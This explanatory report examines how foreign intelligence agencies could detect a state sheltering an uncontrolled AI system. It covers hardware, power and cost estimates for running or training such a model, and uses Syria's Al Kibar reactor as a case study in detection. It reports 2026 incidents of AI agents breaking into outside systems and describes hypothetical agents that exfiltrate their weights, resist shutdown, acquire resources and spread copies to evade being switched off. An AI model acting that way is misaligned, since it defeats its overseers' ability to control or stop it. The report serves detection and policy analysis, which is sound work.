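# Observable signs that a state may be sheltering an uncontrolled AI system

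## What sheltering an uncontrolled AI would mean, and what counts as a sign of it

Sheltering an uncontrolled AI is a hypothetical act in which a government knowingly gives hardware, electricity, money or protection from outside action to an AI system that its developer can no longer direct or shut down. Researchers who study AI risk have written a good deal about how a system might escape, and intelligence agencies have decades of practice at finding what other governments hide. This report draws on both fields to describe what an agency in one country could observe if another country sheltered such a system.

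Nobody has publicly reported a state sheltering an uncontrolled AI. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue activity into four types. It holds that two have already happened, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, while full escape and infiltration by insiders remain hypothetical. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists further cases of AI agents reaching outside systems without authorization that became public by late October. The agents in the July break-in ran on OpenAI's own machines throughout, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out in *on the loose*, so somebody could ultimately have cut the power.

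A government that sheltered an uncontrolled AI system would try to keep it secret, so the lack of a publicly known case is weak evidence that it has never happened. Without a known case, every claim about what sheltering would look like has to rely on indirect evidence: covert weapons programs, especially nuclear ones, that other states found or failed to find; research into how states might verify one another's AI activity; or the incidents of 2026. These sources are not equally useful. The history of a hidden reactor, for example, is better evidence of how governments conceal buildings than of how software would behave under a state's protection.

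### The system and its host

An uncontrolled AI is a system that keeps operating even though its developer or lawful operator can no longer direct it or shut it down. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI used the term "loss of control" in a similar sense in September 2026. Hindustan Times reports in *‘Significant loss of control’* that the panel meant a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

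Other definitions include damage. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes oversight failing in ways that lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades cases by severity and permanence. Its mildest grade, "deviation", covers some harm or inconvenience below the threshold at which US agencies would call it a national-level event. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain, while a "strict" one is maximally severe and permanent. A definition used for detection is better without damage, because a sheltered system might do nothing visibly harmful for years, and foreign agencies would then have to find it from signs of its upkeep. Shelter does affect how a case is graded, however, because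 the government sheltering the system would make it harder for others to contain.

News coverage in 2026 uses looser terms than "uncontrolled". The most common is "rogue", which Mint calls fuzzy in *Rogue Chinese bots*. Rowan Howard-Jones, a researcher Mint consulted, applies it roughly to any agent that acts outside the bounds of its task, which an agent can do while its operator can still shut it down. The operator may also still be able to shut down an agent in a "control incident", a term that three US agencies defined in voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. Eurasia Review, in *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, summarizes it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, with no operator or adversary directing it. Such an incident may be over within an hour, whereas being uncontrolled is a lasting condition.

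Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes nearly the same distinction. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, he calls the agents of summer 2026 "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for agents that could obtain computing resources, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. Euronews, in *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026), sums up the worry as agents that never stop. Hayum names three ways an agent might come to behave this way. Someone could instruct it to survive, someone could give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent could conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to finish its work. None of these requires a conscious machine. Hyperdimensional argues that any capable agent with a long-term objective may have reason to keep its access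 to computers, money and copies of itself, because losing them would hinder the objective.

A host would be attractive to an uncontrolled AI because large AI models are expensive to run. Most software costs almost nothing to run once written, but a large model needs a lot of computation, and therefore energy and money, for every hour of operation. Running one physically requires its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and a supply of accelerators, chips specialized for AI computation such as the graphics processors in data centers. Whoever holds both can run the model. Analysts often count the chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator.

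In a simple hypothetical case of sheltering, a system copies its weights to rented servers abroad during testing. The developer notices and deletes its own copy, but the copy abroad remains. The servers have to be paid for, and the provider could close the account at any time. The system, or an intermediary it has paid, contacts an official of a government that has few AI researchers and several enemies. The government offers a guarded data center with AI accelerators and a power supply, and agrees to keep foreign police and engineers away. In return, the system looks for weaknesses in other countries' software, helps design weapons, or earns money for the government.

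This is an extrapolation and isn't based on any documented event. Hyperdimensional expects escaped agents to support themselves through online piecework, crime or selling services to people, and to spread across dozens of commercial cloud providers, which would make them very hard to dismantle. With a government host, the system would get its computing power through a bargain with the state instead of renting it. It would also tend to be concentrated in a few places, which would make it easier to detect, because a hall of accelerators has a fixed location and many small rentals look like those of ordinary customers.

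Under the definition, a state shelters an uncontrolled AI system only if it does so knowingly. If an escaped system hides among a cloud company's customers without the government's knowledge, the country is an unwitting host, and outside observers would see its officials behaving as usual. A government that learns of such a system on its territory and blocks every foreign attempt to reach it is sheltering it, even if the state supplies no hardware.

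It is unclear whether any government would want to shelter an escaped AI system. The system might be more capable than anything the state could build or buy, but the state could not control it either. A government with the necessary accelerators has safer options. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, or steal the weights of a better model and run the copy itself. This matters when interpreting evidence, because the safer options leave many of the same traces as sheltering an escaped system.

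### Three explanations for every sign

If a country with a small technology industry buys far more accelerators than its companies could use, it may be sheltering an uncontrolled AI system. It may also be running a secret national program, which is a hidden AI effort that the state itself directs, using its own models or stolen ones. Or the purchases could come from ordinary activity with no hidden AI effort behind it, such as civil data centers, cryptocurrency mining, or traders reselling chips across the border.

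Sheltering is hard to distinguish from a secret national program. A state that shelters an AI system does not command it and gets things from it only by exchange. A stolen model belongs with secret national programs because the thieves can direct or stop the copy. The case can cause confusion because the model's developer no longer can.

Cases could cross the boundary in either direction. A host might gradually learn to direct the system, by retraining it or by keeping the only off switch, until the arrangement differed from a national program only in its origin. Or a state could lose control of a system that its own laboratory had built, and its officials might keep the machines running because they were unwilling to give up the benefits or admit the failure. The lawful operator would then also be the host. Satellites could not detect when either change happened, because the same weights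 on the same accelerators draw the same current regardless of who, if anyone, controls the system.

Ordinary activity is by far the most common of the three explanations. In November 2026 a run of technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology contact of his believed "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, in IBTimes UK, reports that investigations traced the aviation agency's trouble to a router installation, the bank's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity. This was a false alarm, a suspicion of something that is not there. The opposite error is a miss, a real case that nobody detects. An agency that reacts to fewer signs will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases,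 and only better evidence reduces both.

### Indicators and what they are worth

Warning analysts use "indicator" for a sign they list in advance as worth watching for, and "indication" for that sign once they have observed it. The practice goes back to the early Cold War, when US agencies listed what they would expect to see before a missile launch or a large troop deployment. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI, linking indicators to the question "What should we watch for?" and indications to "What are we seeing happen?" It also quotes the US military's definition of an indicator, which covers information about an adversary's intention as well as its capability. In the case of sheltering, a sign of capability can reveal little about intention. A delivery of accelerators, for example, is evidence of what a government could do, but almost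 no evidence of what it intends to host.

Existing lists of AI indicators are meant for a system's developers and users, who can read its logs and test its answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for example, propose seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorized acquisition of resources. These are behaviors of the AI system itself. Even resource acquisition, the indicator closest to this subject, is detected through odd network connections and permission requests. A foreign intelligence service has no such access, so its list has to describe the host country: what it imports and builds, how much electricity it uses, where its money moves, and what its hackers and weapons laboratories can suddenly do.

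Some of these indicators are signatures, which are measurable physical traces of an activity, such as heat, cooling equipment or electrical load. Signatures are hard to hide because a hall of accelerators has to release its heat. But the heat is the same whatever the chips are computing, so it cannot be used to identify the workload.

How much a sign should change an analyst's mind depends partly on the base rate, which is how common sheltering is before anyone has seen a sign. That rate is very low, and nobody can calculate it because there are no known cases to count. Test results do not provide it either. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, but Eurasia Review warns against treating that as a failure rate for AI products, given that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The figure is an even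 worse estimate of how often systems escape and find a government to take them in.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sign is under one explanation than under another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret purchase of several thousand accelerators through front companies would occur in 80 percent of countries sheltering an AI, 80 percent of countries with a secret national program, and 10 percent of countries with only ordinary activity, where smugglers buy for resale. The ratio between sheltering and ordinary activity is 80 to 10, or eight, so the purchase is evidence for sheltering over ordinary activity. The ratio between sheltering and a secret national program is 80 to 80, or one. An analyst who thought a secret program was twenty times more likely than sheltering before the purchase should therefore still think so afterwards.

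The factor of eight is also weaker evidence than it looks. If ordinary activity was a thousand times more likely than sheltering before the purchase came to light, it is still 125 times more likely afterward.

So an indicator belongs on the list if it is much more common under sheltering than under the alternatives, even if most sheltering cases would never show it. A sign that appeared in one sheltering case in ten, but only one secret program in a hundred, would have a ratio of ten. Seeing it would cut the analyst's odds in favor of a secret program from twenty to one to two to one. The absence of a sign is also evidence. On the same invented numbers, 20 percent of sheltering governments and 90 percent of ordinary countries would make no secret purchase, so its absence favors ordinary activity by four and a half to one. That holds only if the agency would have caught a purchase, which is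 often the weakest assumption when a government is trying to hide. The ratios themselves are judgments. An agency can count real countries for ordinary activity and borrow from nuclear history for secret programs, but it has to estimate the figure for sheltering by reasoning about what a host would need.

### How agencies collect the evidence

Agencies collect indications in several ways. Imagery, mostly from satellites, shows buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and the pace of construction. Signals interception picks up communications and other electronic emissions, from an official's phone call to a new facility's data traffic. Human sources with access, such as an engineer who installed the server racks or a clerk in the ministry that paid for them, pass on what they know. Instruments record physical signatures such as heat, electrical load, vibration or chemical traces, often from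 a distance. Trade and financial records, including customs declarations, company registers, bank transfers and cryptocurrency ledgers, show who bought what and with whose money.

In arms control, "national technical means" refers to satellites, signals interception and other collection that a state runs without the target's consent. A government sheltering an AI would be unlikely to agree to inspections, so foreign agencies would rely mainly on national technical means, human sources and whatever records they could get.

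Imagery, physical measurement and trade records are good ways to establish that a large computing facility exists and roughly how large it is. But whether a state is sheltering an uncontrolled AI depends on what officials know and who directs the machine. Imagery will not show those facts, which are found in conversations, in documents and on the servers themselves, but an intercepted message or a well-placed source might reveal them.

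## How much hardware, electricity and staff a sheltered AI would need

Satellites and customs records can help find a sheltered AI only if its host builds or buys something large enough to notice. How much hardware the AI needs depends mostly on what it does. One running copy of a large model fits in a server room, but thousands of copies need a data center, and training a more capable successor may occupy a data center for months.

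The figures in this section come from the published requirements of open-weight models, research on verifying AI agreements, and calculations based on both. The sizes of the leading closed models are not public, so an escaped closed model could be considerably larger than the example here.

### Keeping one copy running

Developers usually give a model's size in parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about one trillion parameters. Moonshot publishes it at one byte (8 bits) per parameter, so the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

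To run at a useful speed, the model needs all of those weights in the accelerators' fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 would barely hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and manufacturers usually sell accelerators in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is 16. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from a project that makes software for running models, also lists 16 accelerators as the smallest cluster that can run the 8-bit model on long documents.

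A host can use fewer GPUs if it compresses the weights, though this can make the model somewhat less accurate. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the family, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 594 at 4 bits, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. The 4-bit version runs on eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s, or on four of the newer B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*.

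The 16 accelerators draw about 16 kilowatts, at roughly 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares a gigawatt to the electricity use of about a million US homes, so one copy would use about as much as 16 homes. Cooling and power conversion add to this. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a whole facility's peak demand is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. The total is therefore 19 to 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building or army barracks could supply.

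The sizes of closed models are unknown, but even a model ten times as large as Kimi K2 would need only a small installation. Memory grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so such a model would need about 160 accelerators and 160 kilowatts. Newer chips reduce the number of accelerators needed. NVIDIA's deployment guide *Kimi K3* includes a setup with 16 GB300 accelerators for that model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

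A copy that isn't running needs no accelerators. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, so a host that lost every machine could restart the model on new ones from a spare copy kept in a safe.

### Running many copies

One copy can do many jobs at once. One of vLLM's sample configurations for 16 accelerators allows up to 256 simultaneous requests, although each then runs more slowly than it would alone. Kimi K2 has the spare computing capacity for this because it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which keeps all trillion parameters in memory but uses only about 32 billion of them to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Memory therefore determines the minimum number of accelerators, and with a single user much of their computing capacity would sit idle.

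Larger installations use their accelerators more efficiently. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running the model on 128 H200s. It reports that mixture-of-experts models need large batches of requests to keep the accelerators busy, and that the cost per token falls as the installation grows. This gives a host a reason to put its accelerators in one place, even though doing so raises the risk of detection.

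The number of copies a host would want depends on the work. Advising a minister takes one copy, but searching other countries' software for weaknesses could occupy almost any number, because each can search a different part of the code. At 16 accelerators per copy, 1,000 accelerators hold 62 copies. With vLLM's limit of 256 requests each, those copies could handle nearly 16,000 requests at a time on about 1 megawatt. That could cover most of what a small state might want from an AI workforce, if the model were good enough.

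### Training a successor

Training takes far more computation than running a copy. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token of training text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. By that rule, its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. At a third of that speed, 1,000 H100s would finish the training in about a month.

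That is a lower bound. It leaves out failed runs, the smaller experiments that developers use to choose a design, and most of the work of making the model good at long tasks. The French company Mistral used about twenty times more accelerator time than in the calculation above to train its one-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell accelerators. Each is worth about two and a half H100s on Nvidia's published specifications, for a total of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the gap is because Mistral Large 4 has more active parameters. Exact comparisons are difficult because, as Franzen notes, AI companies do not publish training-compute data on a uniform basis.

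A successor that could compete with the best closed models would probably need even more. According to Epoch AI, the leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest of 2026 to have 1.4 million.

The system could, however, train its existing weights further instead of starting from nothing. Mistral did this with Large 4 between the public preview and the release of the weights in October 2026. It spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 percent. Further training might be enough for a host that wanted a model better at hacking rather than a new general model.

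Staff needs are harder to estimate than hardware needs because no one knows how much research an escaped system could do without human help. Mistral's science team has roughly 300 people, and a state with few AI researchers could not quietly hire that many. A capable system might do much of the research itself, in which case a large recruitment drive would be a sign of a secret national program rather than of sheltering.

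### Four sizes of facility

| H100-equivalents | Enough for | Power | Floor space | Hardware cost | Operating staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | One copy of a one-trillion-parameter model | 16 kW | Part of a room | $0.4 million | 1 to 5 |
| 1,000 | About 60 copies, or a month's training at the lower bound | 1 MW | About 200 m² | $26 million | About 10 |
| 10,000 | About 600 copies, or training on the scale of Mistral Large 4 | 10 MW | About 2,000 m² | $260 million | 25 to 50 |
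| 100,000 | About 6,000 copies, or training at a leading data center of mid-2024 | 100 MW | About 20,000 m² | $2.6 billion | 100 to 200 |

The power figures for 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents and the floor space for 10,000 come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements. The other entries in those two columns scale these figures in proportion. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container, which has nearly 30 square meters of floor. Proportional scaling would give 20 square meters, so it works reasonably well for small sites.

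The cost column uses Epoch AI's estimate that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $26,000 per H100-equivalent at 1 kilowatt each. Land, buildings and utility works add $12,000 per H100-equivalent, bringing the total for the 10,000 tier to about $380 million. These figures are averages for large commercial projects. A host buying through smugglers would pay more, and one buying a few servers at a time might too.

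The figures also depend on the chip generation. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, while newer chips do more computation per watt. A host with the latest chips would therefore need less money and electricity than the table suggests, and one limited to older chips would need more.

The staff estimates in the table are the least reliable because they are based on an assumption about shifts rather than data from real sites. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. The estimates allow for two such posts at 1,000 H100-equivalents, five to ten at 10,000, and 20 to 40 at 100,000. They exclude guards, construction crews and researchers. The AI could administer its own software, but people would still have to replace failed parts and maintain the cooling.

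Data centers below about 10 megawatts cannot be reliably identified in satellite images, so imagery is useful mainly for the two larger tiers. The 1,000 tier may be the most troublesome for a foreign agency because it can give a government thousands of parallel workers but needs only a modest building and about ten technicians.

### How fast the requirement is falling

The table describes 2026, and the computing needed for a given capability is falling. Koopmanschap and Barten name two causes. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, which moves a given task to a smaller tier. Better hardware fits the same computation into less space, and new training methods that need less communication between chips let developers spread it over several sites or consumer graphics cards. They give no yearly rate for either trend, but they say the pace will determine how long current enforcement measures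 remain viable.

Recent open-weight models show that developers can get strong results with fewer training tokens or parameters, but the size of the saving varies widely. A.X K2 used about 15 percent fewer training tokens than its predecessor and still scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some tests. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) claims a far bigger gain, with a 250-billion-parameter model roughly matching the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a test of Korean office work, which Solar Open 2 was particularly designed to do. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a 375-billion-parameter model that came first or second on most agentic and coding tests against four open models, most of them larger. The developers reported all of these results themselves.

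Independent scores show a similar but less consistent pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists scores on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, scored 42, ahead of the preview of Mistral Large 4 at 38 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36. But the best open model listed, which scored 46, had a trillion parameters. Small models can evidently beat much larger ones, but comparing models of about the same age cannot show how fast the requirement falls each year.

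How much the table would change depends heavily on that rate. If the requirement halved every two years, a task that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take 50,000 in late 2028, and the agency's problem would be much the same. If it halved every year, the task would take 25,000, which would still need a large and conspicuous site. If it halved every six months, the task would take about 6,000 and draw some 6 megawatts, which is below the size that can be reliably recognized in satellite images. These rates are assumptions chosen to show the range. Only the fastest would make training on the scale of mid-2024's leading data centers too small to recognize reliably by satellite within two years.

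Large sites may also persist, because the falling requirement applies to a fixed level of capability and a host might want more. A system that could break into most foreign networks in 2026 may be mediocre by 2028, when defenders have better models. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centers grew fourteenfold between mid-2024 and 2026, even as models became more efficient. A host could stay small if it wanted only a competent assistant, but it would have to keep building if it wanted an advantage over rich countries.

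### A host with no large facility

The estimates above assume that the host state supplies the machines, but it may not. The system could run on rented or hacked accelerators abroad while the government supplies money, people and legal protection, which would still count as sheltering. This possibility is a serious objection to any search that starts with buildings, especially if one copy needs only 16 accelerators, because many cloud companies could supply that many without finding the order unusual.

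Renting would also be cheap at that size. Epoch AI's figure of $38,000 per H100-equivalent, spread over an assumed four years of use, comes to $9,500 a year, or about $150,000 a year for 16. Electricity, staff and the owner's profit would raise the price, but a government could still easily pay it. A thousand accelerators would cost at least $9.5 million a year, which a ministry could still hide in a larger budget. The system could avoid rent by using hacked machines, but few ordinary computers have enough memory for a large model. It would have to break into data centers or cloud accounts, whose owners might notice the missing capacity.

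If the AI ran on hardware in another country, among the machines of ordinary customers, the state sheltering it would import no unusual accelerators, build no data center, install no cooling equipment, draw no extra electricity and need no technicians to maintain the machines. Even Epoch AI's researchers, who study individual data centers closely, say they sometimes cannot tell who is using one.

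The remaining signs would involve money and people. Someone would have to pay the cloud providers, probably through front companies, and register accounts with names and documents that passed the providers' checks. Officials would have to communicate with the system or its intermediaries. If foreign police traced an account to the host country, its government might refuse to cooperate or might protect the people involved. Any sudden improvement in the host's hacking or weapons work would also remain visible, wherever the computation took place.

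Foreign agencies would gain some access as well. The cloud company would hold payment records, network logs and perhaps the weights themselves, and it might operate under the laws of a country willing to cooperate. Its staff could switch off the machines without entering the host state's territory. To protect the system from this, the host government would have to spread copies over many providers, keep a spare copy at home, or bring the hardware within its own borders, where a larger system would again produce physical signs.

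The objection is weakest for training. A government could rent 16 accelerators in several countries under different names, but 10,000 connected accelerators for two months is a large contract that few companies could fill, and the seller would want to know who the buyer was. The training methods that Koopmanschap and Barten describe could eventually allow such a job to be split across small rentals. Until they work at that scale, a host that wanted to do more than run copies of the system it took in would probably need either its own large facility or a foreign supplier that knew it was selling to an unusual customer.

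## How Syria's reactor at Al Kibar was found, and what stayed hidden

Al Kibar is a site near the Euphrates River in eastern Syria where the Assad government secretly built a nuclear reactor, probably starting in 2001. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, when it was close to operating. Although the project needed a large building and, according to US officials, help from North Korea, US intelligence agencies had hints of it for about six years before they had proof.

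Most of the public detail about the detection comes from the US government, which briefed Congress and the press on 24 April 2008. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is the transcript of the press briefing. The unnamed speakers were describing a success, and they said they hoped disclosure would put pressure on North Korea, Iran and Syria. Inspections in 2026 supported their main claim, that the building was a reactor. The inspectors also found parts of the project that the officials could not identify in 2008.

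### From contacts to a building

The earliest evidence was about the people involved. In 2001, US agencies obtained information that pointed to cooperation between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. It helped analysts understand older reports, from which they estimated that the contacts had probably begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they judged from who was taking part that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they still did not know what the two countries were working on or where.

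For example, the officials said senior staff from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, visited Syria several times before construction began. They also said that in 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria, and that North Korea was looking for a component for a gas-cooled reactor that analysts thought was for the same site. One photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant, whom The Washington Times (2008) names as Chon Chibu, with Syria's top nuclear official. The photograph was undated, but the car behind the two men had Syrian license plates.

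The public heard little of this at the time. Crail notes in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006 did not mention North Korea as a possible supplier of nuclear technology. The 2004 report instead raised the possibility that Syria had received help from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official. Unclassified reports leave out sensitive findings, so analysts may have known of the North Korean connection even though the reports omitted it.

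In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region, again without an exact location. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large building under construction at a remote spot near the river. They then checked older images to see how it was built, but the only good ones showed a building that already looked complete from the outside, so they had no usable picture of the most revealing stage of the work.

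Satellites could have photographed the building at any time, but analysts had no reason to study that stretch of desert until other sources pointed them to it. Even when the location was known, images alone were not enough to identify the building. Crail reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, examined satellite images of the site in October 2007, after the strike, and could not reach a conclusion.

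### How Syria disguised the reactor

The reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated. In this design, carbon dioxide carries heat away from the core, and graphite slows the neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium. Syria therefore did not need a plant to enrich its fuel. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a separate "reprocessing" plant can extract from the used fuel for weapons.

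A reactor like this usually has a recognizable shape, a tall ventilation stack, a large cooling system, and a heavy electricity supply. At Al Kibar, none of these was visible from above. After finishing the main reactor hall, the builders added thin curtain walls and a light false roof, which hid an outline much like the Yongbyon reactor's. The building stood in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor. No power lines led out of the site because Syria had not designed the reactor to generate electricity.

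The ventilation was especially well hidden. *Syria's Short Stack* (Acton 2008) compares the building with the reactor at Yongbyon, which has a tall stack for venting carbon dioxide and a separate cooling tower. Syria did not need a cooling tower because it could discharge hot water into the Euphrates. US government experts thought that air entered through louvers in two structures against an outside wall, and that the stack ended at a hole or cover in the false roof. Once the reactor was running, its operators could have extended a pipe through the opening.

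Acton, a physicist, had argued that if the building was a reactor, it could not be close to completion because it had no stack. He acknowledged in the same post that he had been wrong. The builders evidently knew what analysts would look for. A disguised reactor is about as likely as a warehouse to have no visible stack, so the missing stack should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

### The pipes to the Euphrates

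The disguised reactor still needed cooling. Pumps at the river were to push water through pipes up a canyon to an underground tank at the site. The water would then pass through heat exchangers in the reactor building, absorb heat from the carbon dioxide, and return to the river through a separate pipeline. Syria could bury the tank, but it had to lay pipes across open ground and build a pump house.

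The pipes were evidence of a reactor because the site had no obvious ordinary use for so much water. An oil-fired power plant also needs cooling, but analysts saw no fuel storage or turbines. An irrigation or water-treatment works would have had pipes carrying water onward, but there were none.

Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) quotes a later account by Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time. Hayden said a report from a foreign partner had first identified the building as a reactor. His own analysts had already marked it as suspicious, and he claimed that they would soon have identified the reactor without that report. Once Syria laid the pipes in spring 2007, he said, "there would have been little doubt".

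Nobody can test that claim, since the analysts did have the foreign report. The pipes would also have given little warning. Syria laid them about five months before the strike, at the end of roughly six years of construction. In early August 2007 the pipeline and pump house looked complete, and after that a satellite could have seen nothing more before the reactor started. The officials thought weeks or months of testing were still likely, but they had to assume that Syria could switch the reactor on at any time.

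Syria could also have given the pipes an innocent explanation. After the strike, it began preparing a pipeline to connect the site's pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometers away. The US officials saw this work as part of the cover-up. If Syria had built the pipeline earlier, the pipes to the river would have been much weaker evidence of a reactor.

### Photographs from inside

In spring 2007 US agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken with a handheld camera inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. One showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before workers installed it, with a network of small cooling-water pipes on the outside. Another showed the top of the vessel, where the openings for control rods and fuel were arranged much as they are at Yongbyon. Others showed the exterior before the curtain walls went up.

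Photographs from a secret source can be fakes or show a different place, so analysts compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with the satellite images. For example, they could follow a ventilation duct from a crawlspace to a window in an interior photograph, then find the same duct coming out of the same window in a satellite image. Analysts could not have worked out the building's purpose from the satellite images alone, but the images were good enough to authenticate the photographs that showed it.

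Syria demolished the ruined building on 10 October 2007, working partly at night and under tarpaulins, and had buried the remains by the end of the month. The demolition briefly exposed the heavy concrete structures inside, which unintentionally provided a further check. Their shape and position matched a computer model that US analysts had built from the photographs.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) gives the cover-up as a reason for greater confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The cover-up is weaker evidence than the concrete reactor vessel and shielded rooms for heat exchangers, which an ordinary military base would not contain. Crail reports that President Bashar al-Assad called the site a military facility under construction, and a government might well clear away a secret conventional base too.

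The officials refused to explain how they had obtained the photographs. Some unconfirmed press accounts claim that the photographs came from a Syrian official's hacked laptop, and others, also unconfirmed, that Iran helped pay for the reactor. The officials said they knew of no nuclear connection between Iran and North Korea, but that does not settle whether Iran gave money to Syria.

### Testing other explanations

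According to Hayden, the analysts listed the evidence against each of several explanations for the building, then favored the one that was hardest to refute. Intelligence agencies use methods like this because people who already suspect something tend to collect facts that fit their suspicion, and many facts fit more than one explanation.

A conventional power plant and a water-treatment works did not match the site, for the reasons already given. A research reactor was a closer match, but the officials said the design was less suitable for research than nuclear facilities Syria had already made public. The remaining explanation was a reactor for producing plutonium.

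The analysts then asked whose reactor it was. North Korea had pledged to shut down Yongbyon, so it might have been building a secret replacement abroad. Hayden said his analysts worked very hard on this possibility before rejecting it. At the briefing, the officials said that the reactor was for Syria's own use and that North Korea's motive was cash. Neither account identifies the evidence that ruled out a replacement for Yongbyon.

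The method has a weakness when one of the explanations involves deception. Missing turbines counted against a power plant, but a missing stack did not count against a reactor, because Syria might have hidden one. A theory that a government is hiding something can survive almost any missing sign in this way. An analyst who looked only at the outside of the building could therefore have favored a secret reactor simply because that theory was the hardest to disprove. The photographs prevented this at Al Kibar by giving direct evidence of a reactor.

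Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who published Hayden's remarks, wrote that he was suspicious of accounts so full of the agency's own heroism and good judgment. He accepted that North Koreans were involved but doubted judgments about how much their help mattered, because he thought those judgments rested on the building's resemblance to the reactor at Yongbyon, which was itself largely a copy of earlier reactors.

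A reporter had raised a similar objection in April, pointing out that the design had long been available. The official who answered cited a decade of evidence of cooperation and what agencies had detected since the strike. That is a reasonable answer to whether North Koreans worked at the site, but it does not show that Syria needed them to build the reactor.

Lewis also wondered whether a Syrian review would conclude that North Korea had compromised the project's secrecy while giving help that Syria could have found less conspicuously elsewhere. If North Korea did compromise it, agencies found Al Kibar partly because Syria chose a partner they were already watching. A country that needed less foreign help, or got it from people nobody was following, might have finished its reactor unnoticed. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often agencies find such projects, and any estimate should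 also draw on the record of other covert programs.

### How sure the officials were

The officials had given the president four separate judgments, with different levels of confidence.

| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched the satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea had a long nuclear relationship | High | Visits, meetings and purchases over about a decade |
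| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising afterward | Similarity to Yongbyon, a cargo transfer in 2006, North Korean nuclear officials in the area in 2007 |
| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low | The lack of any other sensible use |

The officials told the president that they believed Syria had a weapons program, but they assigned that judgment "low confidence" because they had little direct evidence. They reasoned that the reactor was useful only for making plutonium, and that Syria would not have accepted the cost and the political risk for any purpose except weapons.

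To make plutonium for a bomb, Syria also needed uranium fuel for the reactor and a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, but the officials could not identify either. One of them said there was no reprocessing facility in the region of Al Kibar. When a reporter objected that the project made no sense without one, the official agreed. The officials also could not describe any Syrian work on designing a weapon.

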